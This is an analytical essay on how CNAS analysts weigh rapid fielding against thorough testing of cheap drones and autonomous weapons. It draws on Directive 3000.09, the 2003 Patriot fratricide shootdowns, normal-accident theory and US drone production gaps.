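# How analysts at the Center for a New American Security weigh speed against assurance in drone and autonomous warfare

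## The analysts, the weapons and the choice between fielding sooner and testing longer

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies US defense and foreign policy. Several of its analysts write about drones and about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Stacie Pettyjohn and her co-authors argue that the US military needs many more cheap drones and is getting them too slowly. The Pentagon started its Replicator program in 2023 to fix this shortage. Paul Scharre warns that weapons which choose their own targets will sometimes attack the wrong ones, and cites cases such as the highly automated Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Josh Wallin works on how the Pentagon could test such systems as fast as the technology changes.

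Suppose a company offers a commander a small drone with a camera and software that recognizes armored vehicles. It is a kamikaze drone, also called a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself by crashing into its target. It is also attritable, the Pentagon's term for cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. The commander can have several thousand this year, relying on the trials so far, or get them a year later, after testers have flown them in rain and smoke, against decoys and jamming, and over roads where farm tractors mix with tanks.

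If war comes during that year, the commander who waited may be outnumbered or left with older drones whose radio links the enemy can jam. The enemy may also have adopted new camouflage and decoys by then, making some of what the testers learned outdated. The commander who took the drones early risks the software steering one of them into a bus or an allied vehicle. Soldiers call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces fratricide.

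Even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to test a weapon before fielding it, because troops may not use one they don't trust. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, argues in Jordan Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that unreliable or unsafe weapons by definition do not work well, and that commanders whose lives depend on them have every reason to get this right. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that a formal review can build trust among troops who would otherwise hesitate to use the weapons.

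The Pentagon uses trials and analysis, which it calls test and evaluation, to judge whether a system works and is safe to use. The trials are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on testing and other evidence, that a system will do what it should without doing anything it shouldn't. More trials raise that confidence, but in Scharre's view they cannot make it complete, because some failures are normal accidents, which engineers should expect sooner or later in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene.

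### Who the analysts are and who pays for their work

CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its publications reflect "the views of their authors alone". Pettyjohn's call for more drones and Scharre's warnings are therefore their own, and neither analyst is bound by the other's view. For the same reason, "CNAS argues" is nearly always the wrong way to describe what any of the analysts wrote.

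Scharre is CNAS's executive vice president. According to CNAS's *Paul Scharre* page, Scharre is a former Army Ranger who served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, then moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense and led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive was issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Pettyjohn, a senior fellow, directs the CNAS Defense Program and joined it after more than ten years at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the military. CNAS's *Stacie Pettyjohn* page lists drones, munitions stockpiles and wargaming among Pettyjohn's specialties. Wallin is a fellow in the same program. According to CNAS's *Josh Wallin* page, Wallin worked as a software engineer and then on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, and now studies how to test AI systems whose failure could kill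 people.

Of the three, Pettyjohn has written the least about testing. Her 2024 drone reports deal mainly with numbers, range and readiness. According to the CNAS event page, she moderated the launch panel for *Safe and Effective*, Wallin's 2025 report on test and evaluation, but that does not show that she endorses its conclusions. Readers mostly have to infer her position on how much testing a cheap drone needs from her recommendations.

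All three work for an organization that takes money from companies and governments with a stake in the answer. CNAS lists its donors in bands by size of gift. In the year to September 2024, the top band, $500,000 and above, included the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Microsoft, Amazon and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded research on risks from AI. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Taiwan's representative office in the United States each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Two drone makers were in lower bands, with Anduril giving at least $50,000 and Skydio at least $25,000.

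The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts CNAS's income from Pentagon contractors in 2024 at $1.42 million, second only to the Atlantic Council among think tanks that disclose their donors. About 40 percent of the think tanks in the tracker disclose nothing, so CNAS's high rank partly reflects its openness about funding. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* makes a more pointed charge, drawing on reporting by the Intercept. It reports that CNAS received $250,000 in 2016 for a study of drone exports, and that its chief executive at the time sent the proposal to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, asking whether it was what he had in mind. CNAS then published a report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones was driving buyers to China.

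That episode concerned export rules and happened years before Pettyjohn's drone reports. CNAS accepts gifts only if it keeps full control of the content. The donors' interests also conflict. Anduril and Skydio would profit from bulk orders of small drones, while Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin earn much of their money from large, expensive systems that compete for the same budget. None of this determines whether an argument is right, but readers should know it when a CNAS author recommends buying more of something.

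### Three drones on the scale of autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and has no autonomy in its attack. A pilot watching through its camera finds the target and flies the drone into it. The weak point is the radio link, and Horowitz told Schneider that Russian forces constantly jammed Ukrainian FPV pilots. Some units replaced the radio with a fiber-optic cable several kilometers long, which can be cut but not jammed.

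A second remedy for jamming is terminal guidance, the control of the last stretch of flight to the target, which software can take over when the link fails. The pilot picks out a vehicle, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the final kilometer or so without the pilot. Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, as are most guided missiles, because it engages only targets a human has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way, with the operator flying the drone for most of the mission and giving up control only at the final dive.

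With an autonomous weapon, no pilot chooses the target. Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area, switches on its sensor and runs each image through a classifier trained on Russian tanks. If the classifier finds no tank, it moves to the next image, and if it finds one, the drone attacks. A human launched the weapon and chose the area, but no human chose that tank, and no one can call the drone back. The drone in the commander's dilemma is also an autonomous weapon.

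Such weapons are older than the current excitement about AI. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. But a military radar gives off a fairly distinctive signal, and few civilian objects resemble it. An image classifier has a harder job, since it has to separate a tank from everything else on a road in any light and from any angle. (The older method has its own blind spot: as Horowitz points out, the radar might stand on the roof of a school.)

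Russia appears to have fielded a drone of the newer kind, the V2U, which has been in use since February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, relays a New York Times report in which Ukrainian investigators and other experts who examined the wreckage concluded that people had sent the drone to the area and onboard software had selected the target. That conclusion doesn't settle whether the strike was an accident, which depends on whether the software misread the station or did what its programmers wanted.

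The same weapon can be more or less autonomous depending on how its owners use it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets on their own and coordinate as a swarm, a group of drones that adjust to each other's behavior without a pilot for each. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each attack, so in practice the Altius operated as a semi-autonomous weapon. A United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 being used in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer denied it. For reasons like these, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. But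 the Pentagon still has to draw a line, because its rules set different procedures for weapons on either side.

### What Directive 3000.09 required

The 2012 directive had a modest aim. Its guidelines were meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists reported when it came out. These are uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The many possible causes included coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

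Both versions had three main requirements. Weapons had to go through rigorous testing in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Their design had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also needed approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the 2023 version, those officials were the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, along with the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

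Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the old policy, reviews the new text almost line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and finds that it loosened some requirements and tightened others. Testing no longer had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that it would. A new definition clarified that minimizing failures meant reducing them to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. On the stricter side, a weapon now had to complete its attacks within a set area as well as a set time, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. Testing requirements applied however the Pentagon bought the weapon, and monitoring had to continue after fielding. A previously approved weapon also needed a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures changed substantially, a rule that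 could matter a great deal for a cheap drone with frequent software updates.

Several kinds of weapon were exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, an exemption added in 2023
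- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers

A drone with terminal guidance was exempt from approval by senior officials but still had to go through testing. A hand-flown FPV drone may have fallen outside the directive, since the 2023 text excluded munitions that an operator guides manually. The commander's drone needed both approvals. A company could not avoid them by arguing that a human had selected "armored vehicles" as the target, because the 2023 version allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target or a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. It still leaves hard cases, such as Just Security's example of a swarm sent against a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones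 may then search for the individual tanks.

The deputy secretary of defense could also save time by waiving the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and after 2023 any one of the officials concerned could request a waiver. Scharre calls the provision an escape clause from the approval process. As worded, though, the waiver applied only to the review, so the separate section on testing remained in force.

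Neither version of the directive requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people, including senior defense officials, believe it does. Horowitz writes that the document omits the phrase on purpose. The commander who authorizes the use of force and the operator who launches the weapon could exercise human judgment earlier. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic and it fires without further approval. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate document, does commit the United States to a human in the loop for decisions on using nuclear weapons.

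The directive also did not ban any type of autonomous weapon or regulate research and prototypes. Just Security infers from it that the US military currently authorizes no offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Both readings can be right, because such a weapon would need approvals, and none have been publicly reported. Horowitz thinks mistaken beliefs about the policy have slowed the services more than the policy itself, and he says any sound weapon should meet its requirements anyway. As an author of the policy, he has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the text supports his main point, and a service could have begun flying the commander's drone in experiments without seeking approval under the directive.

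The directive gave much less guidance on how long those experiments should last. It called for "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" without defining either in numbers. The 2023 version made the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The commander could learn from it which officials had to be satisfied before the drones reached the troops, but those officials still had to judge whether another year of trials was worth the wait. In mid-2026 the White House ordered a review and update of the whole policy within 90 days.

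## 2003–2021: Why Scharre expects autonomous weapons to fail

Scharre's main military example of a normal accident involves the Patriot, an established weapon rather than a hurried prototype. The Patriot uses radar, computers and interceptor missiles to defend troops against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The US Army fielded it in January 1984 and had 19 years of experience with it, including one war, by the time of the two shootdowns in 2003.

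In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the Patriot's trouble to its two modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the weapon since the late 1970s, and CNAS published his account with a preface by Scharre. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers had borrowed the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, far above any friendly aircraft. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded air, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a human to manage each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The results impressed the Army. Hawley warned about overreliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but the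 Army went on to reduce both the training and the experience of its crews.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado began its descent toward an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. (Scharre dates this a day later.) A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery itself. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), partly blamed the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

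An electronic identification system should have caught the mistake. The battery sent an encrypted query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. A power failure had most likely disabled its equipment without setting off a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. Its main communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the rules let them fire in self-defense. Their missile killed both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

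Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a second look at each target. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order effectively gave permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the nearby jet instead.

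Both times, a human had to act before the system could launch. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but most of what they knew about the target came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. In the other shootdown, the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, so he did not realize that he was making the decision to fire. Commanders had added the standby rule for safety, but it made this mistake possible. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unjust because the crews had done what the Army taught them. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley argues that even well-trained people are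 bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

The Army also lost the use of the Patriot because of the shootdowns. Within two days of the first one, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's radar. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order, as Hawley writes, in essence took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. In terms of usable weapons, this was worse than a late delivery, because the Army had shipped and crewed batteries that it could not rely on.

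### Why more testing would not be enough

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains the shootdowns using a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow illustrated with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. A backup valve was closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators. Perrow called such systems complex because their parts can affect each other in ways nobody anticipated. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before people can work out what is happening. Without slack, failures in a complex system become disasters rather than puzzles, and the Patriot crew had about a minute of slack.

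Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Scharre cites estimates that ordinary commercial software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would never matter, but it is hard to know which will. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, their onboard computers shut down. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the date line was well known.

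Even rare errors also add up when a weapon is used heavily. During the invasion, 60 Patriot batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which created millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. A weapon that handled 9,999 out of 10,000 such encounters correctly would still make hundreds of mistakes over millions of encounters.

An accident that is inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" could still happen once a week or once a century, and Scharre concedes that engineers often cannot predict the rate. A commander therefore cannot use the theory to calculate whether another year of trials is worth the delay, though it does give a reason to distrust anyone who offers a very precise estimate of the risk.

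In war, an enemy will also look for ways to make an autonomous weapon fail, such as hacking it, feeding it false data, or learning its habits and exploiting them. Image classifiers are an attractive target because their mistakes don't resemble human ones. In one experiment Scharre describes, a neural network identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A tester who asks what might confuse a soldier would not think to try those patterns.

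Since precautions won't prevent every failure, Scharre also asks how much damage a weapon can do before a human can stop it. He compares three weapons that could all carry the same flawed radar-seeking sensor. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar its operator has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for two and a half hours, and its operators may not be able to call it back, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

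By this measure, one cheap kamikaze drone is not very dangerous, because it has a small warhead and can make only one mistake. But militaries want to buy such drones by the thousand, and the drones may all run the same software. Scharre thinks this is an important difference from human soldiers, who make plenty of mistakes but almost never thousands of identical ones at once.

### A worked example of a shared fault

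Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than CNAS data, that a commander launches 1,000 drones and each independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, for example because of a loose wire. The average number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Between 4 and 16 drones will fail in roughly 19 launches out of 20, so the commander can plan for those losses.

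Suppose instead that the wiring is perfect, but all 1,000 drones share a software fault that has a 1 percent chance of being triggered by conditions on the day. The average is still 10 failures, but 99 launches out of 100 have none and the other has 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 100. If the fault makes the drones miss, the commander has lost an attack. If it makes them turn on friendly vehicles, the result is what Scharre calls mass fratricide.

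Trials are much better at finding independent faults than shared ones. If each flight has an independent 1 percent chance of failure, 100 test flights have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But if low sun on a wet road triggers a shared fault, and every test day is dry, even 10,000 flights won't reveal it. Testers would have to vary the conditions, which takes longer than repeating flights and requires someone to think of testing on wet roads.

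The commander could also launch 50 drones at a time and check what they hit. If the trigger was present all day, the first wave would fail and the other 950 would stay on the ground. Scharre recommends human approval of each attack for a similar reason. He compares it to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, because it keeps one failure from leading straight to the next. However, launching in waves gives up much of the advantage of having 1,000 drones, which is that they can all arrive at once.

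### People who run dangerous systems well

*Army of None*, Scharre's 2018 book, contrasts the Patriot crews with the sailors who operate Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Aegis also has an automatic mode, but its crews decide in advance which kinds of target the ship may engage on its own, and they have a physical key that blocks firing. They use the automatic mode to carry out decisions they have already made, while the Patriot crews had learned to rely on the machine for them.

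The 2016 report gives two more examples. The C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at US bases, automatically creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a human still checks each target. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety program called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the program. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy this for all their autonomous weapons. Submariners are a small, highly trained community, very unlike a force that hands out thousands of disposable drones.

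In *Army of None*, a 2018 Carnegie Council talk about his book, Scharre also asks why weapons that hunt for their own targets had remained rare for decades. In the 1980s the Navy had a missile that could search for Soviet ships over the horizon, but retired it in the 1990s. Each ship carried only a few of these expensive missiles, and officers told him they had been reluctant to fire one without knowing where the target was. Scharre expects reusable drones to remove that obstacle, since a drone that finds nothing can fly home. Very cheap drones would remove it too, because a commander can afford to waste them.

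### Why competition could make accidents more likely

In *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre argued that talk of an "AI arms race" misrepresents the dangers of AI and creates new ones. He gave his full reasoning in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending rises abnormally fast. One definition puts normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre prefers to call the competition a "security dilemma", in which each country's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and push them to respond.

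The "race" label matters because people who believe they are in a race may skip tests. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom on safety", and his main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own downwash. In April 2000, a V-22 entered this state and crashed, killing 19 service members.

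The V-22 example supports only half of the claim. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft. The case shows that hurried programs can cut tests, with deadly results. Competition between countries could plausibly have the same effect, but Scharre offers no case of an AI weapon in which it did.

Scharre also worries that fighting could become too fast for people to control. In the 2010 flash crash, US share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading made the fall worse. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described a "flash war" in which thousands of drones on each side react to one another while humans watch like coaches from the sidelines. Each side would have to automate further to keep up, even if its officers didn't want to. No one could pause the fighting the way exchanges can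 halt trading when prices move too quickly.

A flash war between physical machines is a distant prospect and a weak reason to hold back a cheap drone today. Scharre told a Carnegie Council audience in 2018 that such a war was probably not very plausible, because vehicles and missiles take time to move. In 2025 he thought something like it might be 30 or 40 years away. He expected humans to lose control much sooner in cyberspace, where attacks can take seconds.

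### Ding's alternative explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Scharre and others start their explanations of accidents too late in the process. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that many military software accidents begin years earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write detailed requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users can properly influence it only during the final tests. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

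The Patriot fits this account well. Its identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and a Pentagon advisory board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding also cites Scharre's own observation that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor trained crews for it. In the Tornado's case, testers had found the risk, and longer testing would not have helped unless someone acted on the results. Ding accepts that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown was harder to foresee and closer to a normal accident.

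An earlier Patriot failure is even harder to explain as a normal accident, and it resulted from a slow update rather than hasty fielding. In 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot failed to intercept it. The software's timing drifted the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running that long.

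Ding finds the same pattern in two Navy accidents. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, reported that an Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing, then shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. During development, an engineer with combat experience had pushed for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the ship didn't have one. In 2017 ten sailors died when the USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker after confusion over its touch-screen steering. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

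Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works with users from the start and revises its programs often. Its planning tool broke down during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which involved far more flights than the tool could handle, and the team fixed it within 12 hours.

Three accidents and one success are thin evidence for a general theory. The waterfall method was standard for decades, so it also produced many systems that never had a serious accident, and Ding does not compare accident rates. The success was a flight-planning tool used in a single operation. Ding also doubts that constant updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control. The rival explanations overlap as well. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but also blames the waterfall method, and Scharre agrees that better design and training could have prevented some of the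 failures.

Ding's and Scharre's accounts lead to different advice about fielding early and revising often. On Ding's account, giving soldiers an early version is a safety measure, provided that engineers can still change the design and fixes reach the troops quickly. A year of trials on a frozen design might find faults too late to fix them. On Scharre's account, each revision can create interactions that nobody has tested, and an update sent to every drone overnight can give all of them the same fault. Directive 3000.09 addressed that risk by requiring a new review after major changes.

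A commander could follow much of both kinds of advice by taking a few hundred drones early and having pilots choose the targets. The software would only record what it would have attacked. Engineers could compare the software's choices with the pilots' and try each update in one unit before sending it to the rest. But this works only while the pilots have a radio link, and the commander most needs autonomous drones where the enemy has jammed that link.

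## 2022–2026: Pettyjohn's case for cheap drones in large numbers

In CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), Pettyjohn writes that Russia and Ukraine accepted losing small commercial drones to jamming and bought replacements, because protecting them against electronic attack would have raised their price notably. She calls this "resiliency through reconstitution", meaning that a force keeps fighting by replacing its drones, even though few of them survive for long. Most of her later argument for cheap drones builds on this idea, which depends on factories keeping up with the losses.

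### What Pettyjohn found in Ukraine

Pettyjohn studied the war in Ukraine from the invasion in February 2022 to August 2023 and concluded that drones had changed the battlefield but had not revolutionized warfare. They mattered most for scouting and artillery spotting, and even large numbers of small drones could not match the firepower of howitzers. An FPV drone could reach about six times as far as the best antitank missile, but its small warhead was more likely to disable a tank than destroy it, and hitting a weak spot took a skilled pilot. New ideas also spread quickly to the enemy. Ukraine pioneered FPV attacks, and by the summer of 2023 Russia was using them against Ukraine's counteroffensive.

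Humans piloted most of the drones. Pettyjohn found drones working in what she calls "stacks", but no swarms. In a stack, the operators of a team of drones coordinate over software networks, radios or commercial messaging apps. Russian surveillance drones, for example, worked with Lancet kamikaze drones to find and destroy Ukrainian howitzers. Russia and Ukraine both claimed to use AI to help drones hit their targets, but she judged that they probably made only limited use of it.

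Pettyjohn relied mainly on think tank reports, press articles, and photos and videos from social media, along with confidential interviews with US and NATO officials and other experts. She did no fieldwork in Ukraine. Almost all the videos showed successful strikes, and the people who posted them were trying to shape public opinion. She therefore used them as evidence of which drones attacked which kinds of target, and warned that they reveal little about how often the drones worked. That approach is sensible, but it leaves out the failures a tester would most want to know about, such as strikes on the wrong target, which people rarely post.

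The finding on AI has become outdated faster than the others. By June 2026, when Scharre (2026) published *Losing the War of the Future* in Foreign Affairs, many Ukrainian drones had terminal guidance that worked over several hundred meters. Ukraine was also building strike drones that could fly up to 600 miles without GPS by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures. Scharre still described most drones as remotely piloted or simply automated, and expected drones that search wide areas for their own targets to come later. But Russia's V2U could reportedly do this already, and the Zaporizhzhia gas station strike came a month after the article.

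None of this shows that Pettyjohn was wrong about the first 18 months of the war, and nobody has published a reliable count of fully autonomous attacks. But a military that copies Ukraine or Russia in 2026 may be copying weapons that are much more autonomous than the ones she studied.

### Why the Pacific needs different drones

Four months after the Ukraine report, Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell asked whether its lessons would apply to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. For *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), they compiled data on countries' efforts to acquire military drones, and on actual transfers, between January 1995 and September 2023. They also compared the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and ran a tabletop exercise in which participants planned how to use drones around Taiwan. Such an exercise can produce tactics and expose problems, but it can't measure how well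 a drone would perform.

Pettyjohn and her coauthors concluded that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in a war over Taiwan, because it already had a large, varied and fairly cheap fleet and would be fighting close to home. The Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometers wide, and many US forces would have to operate from much farther away. An FPV drone with a range of a few kilometers could help Taiwanese soldiers defending a beach but would be useless to an American unit on another island. Bringing small drones in after the fighting started would tie up scarce transport and put it at risk. They therefore suggested storing some on Taiwan in advance, but warned Washington to weigh the military benefit against the geostrategic risk.

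They wanted the Pentagon to buy more "good enough" long-range drones for its own forces. These would have enough range to be useful in the Pacific and be cheap enough to buy in numbers that could cover heavy losses. They would still cost more than most of Ukraine's drones. A smaller number of stealthy drones would handle surveillance in the most dangerous airspace. "Good enough" here refers to range, price and quantity, and sets no standard for how reliably a drone must recognize its target.

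The authors also recommended kamikaze drones with "relatively simple autonomy" for attacking ships, expecting large numbers to overwhelm the Chinese navy's air defenses. Ships are a sensible place to start because they are large, slow and stand out against open water, so software can find one more easily than it can find a tank on a road full of tractors. Autonomy is also useful far out at sea because a drone there can't count on a radio link to its pilot. But simple autonomy may be able to find a ship without being able to tell a troop carrier from a freighter, which is much harder.

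The report's summary recommends a rigorous program to "test and train" drone pilots to work alongside crewed aircraft and ships, but it recommends nothing similar for the software in the antiship drones. The authors expected most American drones to remain remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, which may explain the emphasis on pilots.

### Replicator and the production gap

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program meant to produce thousands of "attritable autonomous systems" in less than two years. Scharre says it produced only hundreds, and he blames the way the United States builds weapons. Small military drones use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. The Pentagon does not want to depend on China, so it buys much more expensive American drones, many of which still contain Chinese parts. Its suppliers have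 also spent decades making small numbers of very advanced weapons.

He does not list testing among the causes. If he is right, cutting trials would not have turned hundreds of drones into thousands, because the factories and supply chains to build them did not exist.

The current targets are far larger. The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. In June 2026 Scharre put the Army's purchases at 50,000, compared with four million a year for Ukraine, whose economy is 140 times smaller than America's. At that rate Ukraine makes 340,000 drones in about a month. Estimates of Ukraine's output vary, and Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, give two inconsistent ones, both far above America's output: 200,000 a month, which would be 2.4 million a year, and roughly 4.5 million for 2025.

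Closing that gap might not give US forces the drones they need around Taiwan. A billion dollars for 340,000 drones is about $3,000 each. That may buy a short-range drone like most of Ukraine's, but not the long-range kind that Pettyjohn and her co-authors asked for in 2024. At $35,000, the price Scharre gives for an Iranian Shahed kamikaze drone, a billion dollars would buy fewer than 29,000.

### Where Pettyjohn asks for harder tests

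Pettyjohn's clearest statement on testing is about weapons that shoot down drones. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) argue that the Pentagon has bought too few cheap defenses and that China could overwhelm American bases. China's military ordered a million kamikaze drones for delivery by 2026. Their evidence includes a US Army brigade that guarded eight bases in the Middle East and shot down 93 of about 115 attacking drones between October 2023 and February 2024.

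The brigade had received several prototype defenses that had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in trials in the United States, but all of them failed against real Iranian-made drones. The successful shots came from established weapons, most often the Coyote, a small interceptor. The authors conclude that the Pentagon's test and evaluation fosters "a false sense of confidence", and they call for more rigorous and realistic trials, including in real combat where allies can arrange it. They also suspect that four laser weapons the Army sent to the region in 2024 performed poorly because they had been tested too little. Concern about accidentally damaging satellites and other objects in the sky had severely limited the lasers' trials.

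The episode supports fielding early as well as testing harder. Within weeks, combat revealed problems that the trials at home had missed. But the soldiers could take this risk because they also had interceptors that worked. A unit equipped only with the prototypes would have suffered much heavier losses while learning the same lesson.

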